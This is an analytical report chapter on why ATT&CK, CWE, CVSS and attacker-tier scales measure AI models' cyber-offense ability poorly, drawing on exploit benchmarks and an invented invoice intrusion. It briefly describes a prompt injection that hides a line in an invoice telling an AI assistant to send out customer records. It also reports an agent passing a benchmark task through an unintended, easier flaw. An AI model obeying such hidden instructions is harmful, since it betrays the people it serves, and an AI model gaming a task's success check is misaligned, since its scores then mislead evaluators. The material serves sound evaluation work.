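An evaluator cannot measure an AI model's progress by how far to the right its actions fall in the ATT&CK matrix. Suppose a tester gives a model an administrator's login and tells it to delete a folder of business records. The model can do this with a single command, which belongs under Impact, the last column. Another model that finds its own way into the network but gets no further than Discovery, an earlier column, has done far more.

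### One tactic becomes two

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also describes 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 44 mitigations. Separate matrices for mobile phones and industrial control systems each contain 78 techniques.

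The Enterprise matrix had 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE replaced Defense Evasion, which had become very large. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster from April 2023, lists 42 techniques under Defense Evasion and 9 under Lateral Movement.

| Version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
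| 20 | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

The figures for the two earlier versions come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for October and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April.

The two new tactics are Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers attackers who hide or blend in with normal activity while the security systems keep working. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as direct interference with those systems, such as switching off antivirus software or changing a firewall's rules. A defender therefore has to look for suspicious activity in the first case and for security systems that have stopped raising alerts in the second.

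The distinction between Stealth and Defense Impairment is subtle in places. Deleting the history of commands typed on a machine is Stealth, but preventing the machine from recording them is Defense Impairment, as is clearing the Windows event log. MITRE lists some techniques under both.

The change in identifiers makes statistics harder to compare over time. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) explains that Stealth inherited Defense Evasion's old identifier, TA0005, while Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. D3 sells security automation and benefits if the transition looks laborious, but its point is easy to check with an invented example. Suppose a company records 100 actions under TA0005 in March, 30 of which disable security tools. If attackers do the same in May, and none of the actions belongs under both tactics, the company will record only 70 under TA0005. A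 chart of that identifier would appear to show a 30% fall in evasion, even though the attackers' behaviour had not changed.

Scores for AI models can shift in the same way. A model that succeeds at one or more techniques in 12 of version 18's 14 tactics, including Defense Evasion, scores 86%. Once Defense Evasion is split in two, the model covers 12 of 15 tactics, or 80%, if everything it did under Defense Evasion was a form of hiding. If it also disabled a security tool, it covers 13 of 15, or 87%.

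Counting techniques instead of tactics reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. A model that had mastered 108 of the 216 techniques in version 18 would score 50%. If all 108 stayed in the catalogue unchanged, its score would fall to 48.6% in version 19 and 47.6% in version 20.

An evaluator can avoid this by keeping to one version or by recoding the old results. MITRE published a conversion table for the split, but it can't settle every case. In version 18, technique T1211 covered exploiting a software flaw to evade defences. It now covers only exploits used to hide, and a new technique, T1687, covers those used to damage the defences. Somebody therefore has to classify each old T1211 result using full logs of what the model did, which is impossible if the evaluator kept only the scores.

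Keeping to one version can be difficult too. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, states that users creating or editing a custom detection rule can choose only version 19 tactics and techniques.

MITRE had made a similar change before, when it separated Collection from Exfiltration because gathering data and removing it happen at different times and leave different traces. MITRE has good reasons to keep improving the categories, but measuring change over time requires categories that stay the same.

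### What a technique is worth

MITRE introduced sub-techniques partly to make techniques more equal in breadth, but they are still far from equal. The design paper by Strom and colleagues illustrates why, using two candidates for the catalogue, process injection and SQL injection, to show how they decide what deserves an entry.

Process injection means running malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. MITRE lists it as a separate technique, with its variations as sub-techniques, because many groups use it and it differs enough from related methods. SQL injection means typing database commands into a badly protected web form so that the database carries them out. It is one of the best-known ways to attack a website, but it has no entry of its own and is mentioned within Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), a technique for attacking any vulnerable system that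 faces the internet. MITRE reasons that attackers perform SQL injection in only a few ways and that defenders detect and prevent all of them similarly.

This is a reasonable way to organise advice for defenders, but it makes the boundaries between techniques depend partly on what defenders do. The paper's criteria for telling techniques apart include the attacker's objective and actions, who uses the method, what it requires, and how defenders detect and mitigate it, but not the attacker's skill. An entry can record the permissions an attacker needs and the operating systems on which the method works, but it has no field for the expertise, time or money required.

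Counting sub-techniques can produce odd scores. MITRE lists 14 sub-techniques under Hide Artifacts (T1564), for hiding files, windows, user accounts and other traces. A model could earn 14 points by learning all of them, while a model that found and exploited unknown flaws in dozens of web applications could earn only one, for Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190).

An evaluator would probably have to add weights. These would come from the evaluator's judgement about difficulty or danger, and the final score would depend on them at least as much as on ATT&CK.

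A count of techniques also omits orchestration. Anthropic says that a spying campaign it disrupted in November 2025 used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do, and stood out because an AI agent linked them together. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes another case, in which an attacker used commercial AI against 11 Mexican government organisations and a water utility. It reports that the AI identified a neighbouring industrial control environment without any prompting about such systems. An analyst could code the search as Discovery, but would use the same label if a person had thought of searching.

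### How far the catalogue lags behind

The Mexican intrusions took place between December 2025 and February 2026. MITRE added what appears to be the same campaign in version 20, more than seven months after it ended. That delay is not especially long for a curated catalogue with a major release about every six months, since someone must first discover an attack, investigate it and publish a report. But AI development is faster, and several new models may appear in that time.

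Whole categories can take longer to appear. ATT&CK had no tactic for attacks that damage or block systems until 2019, when MITRE added Impact in response to ransomware, disk-wiping attacks and the manipulation of financial transactions. Before that, the catalogue mostly described attackers who wanted to steal information. Tests covering the whole 2018 matrix would have had no category for a model's ability to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom.

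### Would two analysts choose the same techniques?

A score based on ATT&CK also requires different people or programs to assign the same techniques to the same events. The catalogue's design makes disagreement likely even between careful analysts.

One reason is that several techniques can apply to one action. Strom and colleagues give the example of malware that receives its instructions over ordinary web traffic but on an unusual network port, which counts as both Web Protocols and Non-Standard Port. If an analyst notices only one of them, their record will be accurate but incomplete, and it will differ from the record of an analyst who notices both.

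Some techniques also depend on the attacker's purpose. Deleting a file to remove traces is File Deletion, now under Stealth, while deleting the same file to harm the victim is Data Destruction, under Impact, even though the command may be identical. When an AI model deletes a file during a test, the evaluator has to infer the purpose from the task or from any reasoning the model wrote.

The design paper tells analysts to assign a sub-technique if an incident report is specific enough and the broader technique if it is not, and never to record the same procedure under both. It also warns them not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless the report states it or nothing else could have happened. This is good advice, but longer and more careful reports will usually yield more techniques, so the number listed for an attacker partly reflects how thorough the investigation was.

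Suppose two analysts each assign one technique to five of the events in the invoice intrusion. They agree on the email (T1566.001), the login (T1021) and the copying of the records to an outside machine (T1048). For the opening of the invoice, one chooses User Execution and the other Exploitation for Client Execution. For the passwords, one assumes that the accountant's browser had saved them and chooses Credentials from Password Stores, while the other assumes a text file and chooses Unsecured Credentials. Because of these two disagreements, they agree on only three of the seven techniques they named between them (43%), even though their tactics match for all five events.

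These analysts are invented, so the 43% is not an estimate of how often real analysts agree. But the example suggests that results by tactic will be more stable than results by technique, though they lose most of the detail that makes ATT&CK useful. An evaluator who wants to report techniques should have at least two people code a sample independently, and should publish how often they agreed. Deciding which technique each test represents before a model attempts it would help even more, because the label would then not depend on how someone reads the log.

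### MITRE on coverage as a score

MITRE accepts some kinds of measurement with ATT&CK. The design paper suggests using it to find gaps in a company's defences, to compare security products before buying one, and as "one measurement" of how well a security operations centre detects and responds to intrusions. These uses are close to ATT&CK's original purpose in FMX.

MITRE objects to treating the matrix as a checklist to complete. Strom and colleagues extend their warning about complete coverage to the procedures within a single technique, because nobody can know all of those in advance. They ask users to be able to explain which procedures they cover. They also point out that companies could define coverage differently, so two that both claim 80% coverage might mean very different things. One company might say it covers a technique if it records the relevant data, another if it raises an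 alarm, another if it can block the technique, and another only if it has tested any of this with a simulated attack.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does applied research with ATT&CK, has found the same problem in practice. One case study summarised in its *Blog Posts* compared Windows detection with the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. High coverage of techniques concealed gaps in detecting the different ways of carrying them out. Another case study examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and concluded that matching rules to techniques does not show how deep or how good the detection is.

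These warnings concern defenders, but they apply at least as strongly to tests of AI models. A filled cell could mean that a model explained a technique correctly, carried it out once with a prepared tool, or carried it out reliably against a defended network. A chart of coloured cells hides these differences unless the evaluator states the procedure, conditions and success rate for each cell. Evaluators have nevertheless built benchmarks from ATT&CK techniques.

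ATT&CK is more dependable as an index. If an evaluator has tested 20 specific procedures, labelling them with technique identifiers makes it easy to see which kinds of behaviour the tests cover and to find reports of real attackers doing the same. Labelling the 20 results does not make them a measure of overall ability.

### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, which catalogues attacks on AI systems in a layout similar to ATT&CK's. These attacks include corrupting the data a model learns from and hiding instructions in a document so that a model reads and follows them. Despite its name, ATLAS is not a reference for what AI can do in a cyberattack.

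In the invoice intrusion, the attacker might ask an AI model to write the email to the accountant. The model is then a tool, the target is a person, and the email is still phishing in ATT&CK. If the company instead uses an AI assistant to process its invoices, the attacker could hide a line of text in the invoice that tells the assistant to send the customer records to an outside address. The AI system is then the target, even if the attacker wrote the line without AI, and ATLAS has terms for this kind of attack.

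ATT&CK generally classifies AI-assisted attacks by behaviour, not by tool. According to D3 Security, the technique Generate Content (T1683), new in version 19, applies whether the attacker wrote the material, obtained it from someone else or used AI. The identifier alone may therefore not show whether AI was involved, so analysts who want that information have to record it separately. Version 20 added further techniques that MITRE's release notes describe as "AI-focused and AI-enabled".

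Evaluators also need to test separately whether a model resists hidden instructions and how well it can help an attacker break into networks, because the first result is not a reliable guide to the second.

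## CWE, CAPEC and CVSS: software flaws, attack patterns and severity

ATT&CK classifies the use of the flaw in the accountant's document reader under a single entry, Exploitation for Client Execution. But before the attacker could send the invoice, somebody had to find the flaw, understand it and write a file that used it to take control of the computer, which may have taken months. ATT&CK covers most of that work with one entry under Resource Development, Develop Capabilities: Exploits. Its other entries for flaws are mainly about using them, for example to get into a network or gain administrator rights.

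This is reasonable for a catalogue of observed behaviour, but it gives evaluators few categories for an ability that AI developers watch closely. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), one of the two ways a model can reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Evaluators who want finer categories need catalogues of the flaws themselves.

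### From one flaw to a type of mistake

Suppose the invoice file contains a number that gives the size of the supplier's logo. The document reader sets aside memory for a logo of normal size, then copies in as much data as the number specifies without checking it, which is far more than fits. The surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls what it overwrites can make the program run the attacker's code.

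| Scheme | What it describes | The document-reader flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | One specific flaw | No entry until somebody reports it, then an identifier with a year and a number |
| CWE | The type of mistake behind the flaw | Heap-based Buffer Overflow (CWE-122) |
| CAPEC | A way of attacking that type of mistake | Overflow Binary Resource File (CAPEC-44) |
| CVSS | How severe the flaw is | 8.4 out of 10 |

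CVE is the list that Mann and Christey proposed in 1999. Its entry for the flaw in Adobe's PDF reader that the attackers used against Lockheed Martin in March 2009 is CVE-2009-0658.

CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a hierarchy. A heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) is a kind of Out-of-bounds Write (CWE-787), which belongs to a broader class of mistakes in handling the limits of a block of memory (CWE-119). The top category, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime (CWE-664), also covers mistakes unrelated to memory. An analyst who knows only that the document reader wrote outside its allotted memory would be right to choose CWE-787, and one who has read the source code could also correctly choose CWE-122.

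CWE defines weaknesses at different levels of specificity, which affects any count of them. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts the CWE types in security advisories for software that uses language models. Code injection (CWE-94) comes first with 24 occurrences, and command injection (CWE-77) ties for second with 22. The study counts operating-system command injection (CWE-78) separately, although CWE lists it as a more specific form of CWE-77. The ranking therefore depends partly on how specific a CWE type the advisory writers chose.

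CAPEC, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification, describes what attackers do and links these attack patterns to the CWE weaknesses that make them possible. The US Department of Homeland Security released it in 2007, and MITRE now maintains it. CAPEC-44 covers malicious data in files such as images and music, so it applies to the invoice.

Unlike ATT&CK, CAPEC has a field for the skill an attacker needs, rated low, medium or high. The rating applies to the general attack pattern, so it can be the same for overflowing a buffer in an old hobby program and in a modern browser, even though the browser has many more defences.

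### How CVSS produces a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of individual flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, owns the system and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) divides the metrics into four groups. Base metrics describe qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time and across users. Threat metrics cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw or have code to do so. Environmental metrics adapt the score to a particular organisation. Supplemental metrics, such as safety and recovery, add information without changing the score.

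The base metrics, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists with their possible values, give the following result for the document reader:

| Base metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Local | The flaw is in a program that opens files on the accountant's computer |
| Attack Complexity | Low | The invented reader has no built-in protection that the attacker must defeat |
| Attack Requirements | None | The exploit works wherever the reader is installed |
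| Privileges Required | None | The attacker needs no account on the computer |
| User Interaction | Active | The accountant has to open the file |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability of the vulnerable system | High for all three | The attacker can read, change and delete data on the computer |
| Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability of subsequent systems | None for all three | The flaw itself gives no access to other machines |

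The last row leaves out the theft of the customer records because CVSS scores only the flaw, and the attacker reached the file server with a stolen password.

CVSS 3.1 gave each value a numerical weight and put the weights into a formula. CVSS 4.0 starts from six broader ratings, which the documentation on MetaCPAN lists as exploitability, complexity, vulnerable system, subsequent system, exploitation and security requirements. A rating of 0 is the most severe. The document-reader flaw has 1 for exploitability, 2 for subsequent system and 0 for the rest. Exploitation and security requirements are rated 0 because, as FIRST explains, a base score uses worst-case values for threat and environment until someone supplies better information.

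A published table gives 8.7 for the most severe flaws with this combination of ratings. The document-reader flaw is slightly less severe, because the attacker needs a local file and an active user. These differences put it three steps below the top of its exploitability level, and four steps would span the whole level. The table gives 7.0 for the next level down, so the gap is 1.7 points, and three quarters of that is 1.275. The method then averages over the four parts of the rating that could still fall to a lower level. Only exploitability contributes here:

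8.7 − (1.275 ÷ 4) = 8.38, which rounds to 8.4.

This is a "High" score in CVSS. A scorer who counted opening an invoice as passive interaction would get 8.5, and the same flaw scores 7.8 under version 3.1. The decimal place therefore suggests more precision than the method has. The table comes from expert comparisons of how severe different combinations are.

### Why a severe flaw may be easy to exploit

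ATT&CK has no measure of difficulty, and CVSS's Attack Complexity metric only partly supplies one. It has only two values, and Rapid7 (2023) describes it as a consideration of mitigating controls, meaning protections that the attacker has to get around. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* explains that the current version moved some of the older metric's content into a separate one, Attack Requirements, which covers conditions the attack depends on. Neither metric measures how long it takes to find the flaw. Scorers assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses, so a flaw that reviewers missed for ten years can still have low attack complexity.

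The score also falls when the exploit gets harder, which is the wrong direction for a test of ability. If the document reader had a protection that the attacker had to defeat, Attack Complexity would be High and the score would fall from 8.4 to 7.1. The lower score makes sense for a company deciding what to patch, because fewer attackers could exploit the flaw. But an evaluator who weighted tasks by their CVSS scores would give an AI model less credit for the harder exploit.

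### Three benchmarks built from known flaws

AI researchers have used known flaws to test models in different ways. In one benchmark a model must attack a web application, in another it must crash a program, and in a third it must take control of a browser's code engine.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 web application flaws from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's repository of CVE entries. The flaws were published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, affect free and open-source applications, and have a CVSS 3.1 base score of at least 9.0. The researchers included only flaws they could reproduce. A model succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. An automatic grader checks all the goals that apply to the site.

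Because of the severity threshold, almost every task uses a flaw that CVSS rates as low in attack complexity. Under version 3.1, a flaw with high attack complexity can score at most 9.0, and the paper's table of scores shows only one flaw at exactly 9.0. The researchers still needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the application and reproduce the exploit.

The paper is inconsistent about its first results. Its abstract gives a best success rate of 13%, while its results section gives 13% when the model gets no description of the flaw and 25% when it does. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published results on the benchmark, lists 10.0% and 12.5% for the same two settings, and 90.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. However, the 90.0% is from version 1.0 of the benchmark. Auditors later found problems with that version's validity, and the developers have since changed some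 of the success criteria. At least one evaluation on version 1.0 used only 34 of the 40 tasks.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 flaws in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to make them fail. Its tasks do not come from the CVE list, though researchers often group it with CVE-based benchmarks. In the main task, the model gets the unrepaired source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. Both versions contain extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory.

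This rule is easy to automate and leaves little room for dispute. The best model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. GPT-5 later reached 22.0% on a random subset of 300 tasks when the researchers let it reason at length. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Wang and colleagues' website, CyberGym's public leaderboard counts a task as solved if any attempt works, so comparing scores also requires knowing the number of attempts.

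But a crash is only the first step towards an exploit. In the invoice intrusion, a file that only crashed the document reader would have given the attacker nothing. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests the step after the crash. The model receives an input that triggers a known flaw and must produce a working exploit, which it proves by retrieving a secret that it could not read without running unauthorised code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, according to Neowin. The two benchmarks use different sets of flaws, but much of the difference probably comes from the harder task.

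Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the distance from crash to control into smaller steps. They use 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly programs in Chrome, with its normal defences switched on. The model gets a description of the flaw and the code that repaired it. It can then earn up to 16 separate marks, arranged in five levels:

- Reach the faulty code.
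- Trigger the flaw.
- Control memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such flaws.
- Read or write memory outside the sandbox.
- Take over the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

The grader tests each ability directly. For example, to test whether a model can read memory, it hides a random number there and checks whether the model's code can fetch it. Lee and Brumley limited every model to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool, because a limit on time or cost would penalise models with slow or expensive providers.

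The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code, and they crashed V8 fairly often. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox. It did so on one flaw, and it ran its own code only when it used OpenAI's command-line tool. Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that recorded only whether a model crashed V8 would have hidden most of this gap. By September, OpenAI had reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra.

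CVSS scores would not have predicted which tasks were hard. Flaws of this kind in V8 usually score 8.8 under version 3.1, with low attack complexity, which puts them just below CVE-Bench's severity threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, yet three months later almost every public model failed to take control of V8. The models, tools and limits differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large.

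### Do results differ by type of weakness?

The catalogues make it possible to report results by weakness type, but the three benchmarks mostly group their results in other ways.

| Benchmark | Part of the taxonomy it used | Main ways of grouping results |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | CVE entries, their descriptions and a CVSS threshold | The eight attack goals |
| CyberGym | None directly; its flaws come from OSS-Fuzz | Model, information supplied and length of the triggering input |
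| ExploitBench | Known V8 flaws, but its own scale of progress | Level reached and broad class of flaw |

The CyberGym paper groups the benchmark's flaws by 28 types of crash, the most common being a read past the end of a block of memory. Wang and colleagues warn that the crash type may not reflect the underlying mistake, so these types cannot replace CWE. Nearly all the flaws involve memory safety, so a high score provides no evidence about flaws such as a missing permission check on a website.

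Where researchers have compared results by CWE type, the differences are large. *CVE-Factory* (2026) tested 10 models on repairing 190 CVE-listed flaws. The success rate was 46.6% for operating-system command injection but only 10.8% for code injection. In both types, a program treats an outsider's input as instructions, so an average for injection flaws as a whole would hide a fourfold difference. These results are for repair, and the order might be different for attacks.

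Evidence on attacks also suggests that the type of flaw matters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found relatively high success on SQL injection and on flaws that let an attacker read arbitrary files. The software's setup matters too. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three AI agents on 80 CVE-listed flaws of seven types. The agents did well on flaws in simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several components and a login. A CWE number does not record whether the affected program requires a login.

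Differences in difficulty between classes of flaw may not last either. In ExploitBench, several public models gained some control over memory through WebAssembly flaws in which V8 mistakes one type of data for another. None did so through flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates programs into faster code while they run. For Mythos Preview, the class of flaw largely no longer predicted success, so an evaluator who had set difficulty weights from the public models' results would have had to revise them.

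### Old answers and new flaws

A public catalogue is a convenient source of tasks because someone has already confirmed each flaw. But a model may have already seen the answers, because developers collect training data online, where descriptions, fixes and sometimes complete exploits are available. CVE-Bench's "zero-day" setting withholds the description of a flaw from the model, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

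Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it had only eight successes among the newer flaws, so the difference could easily be chance. *SEC-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark, found differences in both directions. These tests give little reason to think that memory explained the early scores, but they are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and they don't show whether memory helps later models that solve most of the tasks.

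Citing concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a new test of 20 severe V8 flaws from June to August 2026 to measure whether models could use them to run their own code. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, scored 39.0% on the new set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits.

The drop does not show how much of the score came from memory, because the tests also differ in other ways. The new test also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI cautions that some of the flaws in it may not allow an attacker to run code at all. Using recent flaws is still the right approach, but it works only for a while, because these flaws will also end up in training data.

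Newly discovered flaws have no CVE entry when a model finds them. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) points out that AI systems already discover zero-day flaws in widely used software, while benchmarks commonly test something other than discovery. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests both discovery and repair, but its 920 flaws are also historical.

A benchmark of known flaws can count the discovery of a new one as a failure. In CyberGym, an input that also crashes the repaired program does not pass. The models produced 759 such inputs. Wang and colleagues investigated them and found nine previously unknown flaws, which had existed for 969 days on average. CVE-Bench can count an attack on the wrong flaw as a success. In one task, an agent ignored the listed flaw in a payroll program and broke in through an easier one in the login form, which counted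 as a success. Both flaws were SQL injection, so the attack matched the listed CWE type but not the CVE entry.

Evaluators can instead let a model search current software for flaws. Wang and colleagues did this with 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which they manually confirmed 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws. An analyst can then assign each flaw a CWE type and a CVSS score. But nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained, so evaluators cannot calculate what share of them GPT-5 found.

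## Scales of skill and strength: the NICE Framework, attacker tiers and AI risk thresholds

The CWE type and CVSS score of the flaw in the accountant's document reader do not show whether finding it took a student a weekend or a paid team six months. Stage models and ATT&CK do not show this either. Two other kinds of framework cover skill and resources. Skill catalogues list what a person must know and be able to do for a particular job. Attacker scales rank operations by the expertise, money, staff and access behind them. AI developers' thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities have more in common with attacker scales than with skill catalogues.

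### Breaking a job into tasks, knowledge and skills

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the NICE Framework. NIST's *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* presents it as a common vocabulary for recruiting, training and keeping staff. *NICE Framework Core Components* divides the framework's short statements into task statements, which define the work to be done, and knowledge and skill statements, which define what somebody must know and be able to do to complete it. A work role groups the statements that belong to one kind of job. *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) lists 962 task, 693 knowledge and 556 skill statements.

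Almost all of the NICE Framework now concerns defence. In March 2025, NIST removed 12 roles for military and intelligence work and left them to a related US Department of Defense framework. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.0.0* (2025) lists the removed roles, several of which together cover the work of an intruder. People in Target Network Analysis study how targets communicate and operate. Those in Exploitation Analysis look for gaps in access and intelligence, and use "all authorized resources and analytic techniques to penetrate targeted networks". Those in Cyberspace Operations move through networks and act inside them. In the invoice intrusion, a lone attacker does all three jobs.

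Statements divide each role further. The examples below are invented, but they follow NICE's form and show how the document-reader part of an Exploitation Analysis job might break down:

| Type | Invented statement |
|---|---|
| Task | Develop a file that runs code through a flaw in a document reader |
| Knowledge | Knowledge of how programs set aside and release memory |
| Knowledge | Knowledge of the file formats that businesses use for invoices |
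| Skill | Skill in finding unchecked lengths in compiled code |
| Skill | Skill in making an exploit work on several versions of a program |

An evaluator can test parts this small separately and see where a model is weak. But the statements have no difficulty grades or pass mark. They also vary in breadth, although NIST tries to control this. In April 2026, for example, it deleted "Skill in allocating resources" as too broad.

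The framework's statements do not separate attackers from defenders very well either. NIST had attached 789 statements to the 12 removed roles but withdrew only 275 of them. It kept the rest because remaining roles used them or because they might be useful elsewhere. This is only a rough sign of how much attack and defence overlap, because some of the 12 roles involve intelligence planning or languages.

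A bigger problem is that an employer can reasonably expect a person with the right knowledge and skills to manage a task, but the same assumption is less safe for AI models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared that model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on written security questions but no better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, with one response allowed per item. In one challenge, it recognised a memory flaw and named a suitable method of attack but did not write a working exploit.

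Lack of ability may not fully explain the model's results. In another challenge, Amazon's content filters stopped the model before it produced the attack code. Krishna and colleagues suspect that safety training held it back elsewhere, though a model that lacked the ability to finish would produce much the same results. Newer models are far better at such challenges, but it is still risky to infer performance from knowledge.

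### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

Attacker scales start instead with the whole operation. The best-known early scale comes from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The Board's task force wanted to know which attackers the department's systems could withstand.

| Tier | Who the attackers are |
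|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivery and the plan |
| II | More experienced people who can write their own tools for publicly known flaws |
| III | People who discover and use unknown malicious code, often to steal personal and corporate data for sale |
| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams of professionals who discover new flaws and develop exploits |
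| V | States that plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or supply |
| VI | States that combine cyber operations with all their military and intelligence capabilities, at scale |

The six tiers form three pairs. Attackers in the lowest pair mainly exploit known flaws, those in the middle pair can find new ones, and those in the top pair can create flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The Defense Science Board illustrates the top pair with a Soviet operation of the 1970s and 1980s. Agents altered a part in 16 electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, so that nearly every keystroke was transmitted to a listening post. The Americans found out only because an allied intelligence service tipped them off.

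The Board puts the investment behind Tiers V and VI at billions of dollars over years, while ready-made attack kits at the low end of the scale sold for between $40 and $4,000.

Each pair also calls for a different response. In the Board's view, good defences can keep out Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, a defender must also be able to limit the damage. Against Tiers V and VI, the United States has to rely partly on deterrence. The tiers therefore help a government decide what to spend money on, and that decision hardly depends on which of a Tier IV team's abilities makes it dangerous.

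### RAND's five levels of operational capacity

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) developed a scale for the narrower purpose of protecting the weights of advanced AI models (the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities) from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels, each by comparison with a team of a certain size.

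| Level | Typical operation | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | Established infrastructure, or an insider's access |
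| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state institution | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The levels grade operations rather than organisations, so an intelligence service can run an OC2 operation. RAND also treats the levels as points on a continuum. Their titles are only examples, and the definitions take precedence.

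The interviewed experts estimated how feasible 38 routes to the weights would be for each level of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged eight of the routes likely to be out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company can use these estimates to decide which protections it needs, and RAND defines a matching security level for each level of attacker. The experts agreed much more about the three lower levels than about the upper two, where the evidence is mostly secret, so the scale is least certain for the most capable attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also applies five levels of attacker to the theft of research ideas.

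### Where the invoice attacker belongs

The customer records, the accountant and the infected invoice are not enough to place the attacker. It depends on where the exploit came from.

| Origin of the exploit | Defense Science Board | RAND | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kit bought for $200, with instructions | Tier I | OC1 | Others did the skilled work, and a few days are enough |
| Written by the attacker for a published flaw that the company had not patched | Tier II | OC2 | One competent person could manage it in several weeks |
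| Built on an unknown flaw after months of searching | Tier III | OC3 | The attacker discovers new flaws, and the work exceeds OC2's time limit |

The steps of a single human attack can belong to different tiers, and the hardest step determines the attacker's rating. In its examples, the Board counts malicious email from an unknown source as Tier I, and an infected attachment that seems to come from a known party as Tier II. If the invoice appeared to come from a regular supplier, the email would be Tier II even in the third case, where the exploit is Tier III.

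An observed attack also sets only a lower limit on the attacker's capability. The Board notes that stronger attackers use the simplest methods that will do the job, partly to hide among ordinary criminals, so an intelligence service might also have bought the $200 kit.

### Threat models: where the frameworks meet

AI developers combine these scales with the stage models and catalogues when they build threat models, which are structured accounts of who might misuse a system, how, and with what result. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report names the Cyber Kill Chain, ATT&CK, and STRIDE, which sorts threats into types.

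STRIDE is a Microsoft scheme for designers of software, who go through each part of a system and ask what could go wrong there. Its name comes from the initials of six threats:

| Threat | Meaning | In the invoice intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be somebody else | The attacker logs in to the file server as the accountant |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | The attacker's data overwrites the document reader's memory |
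| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The server has no log showing who copied the records |
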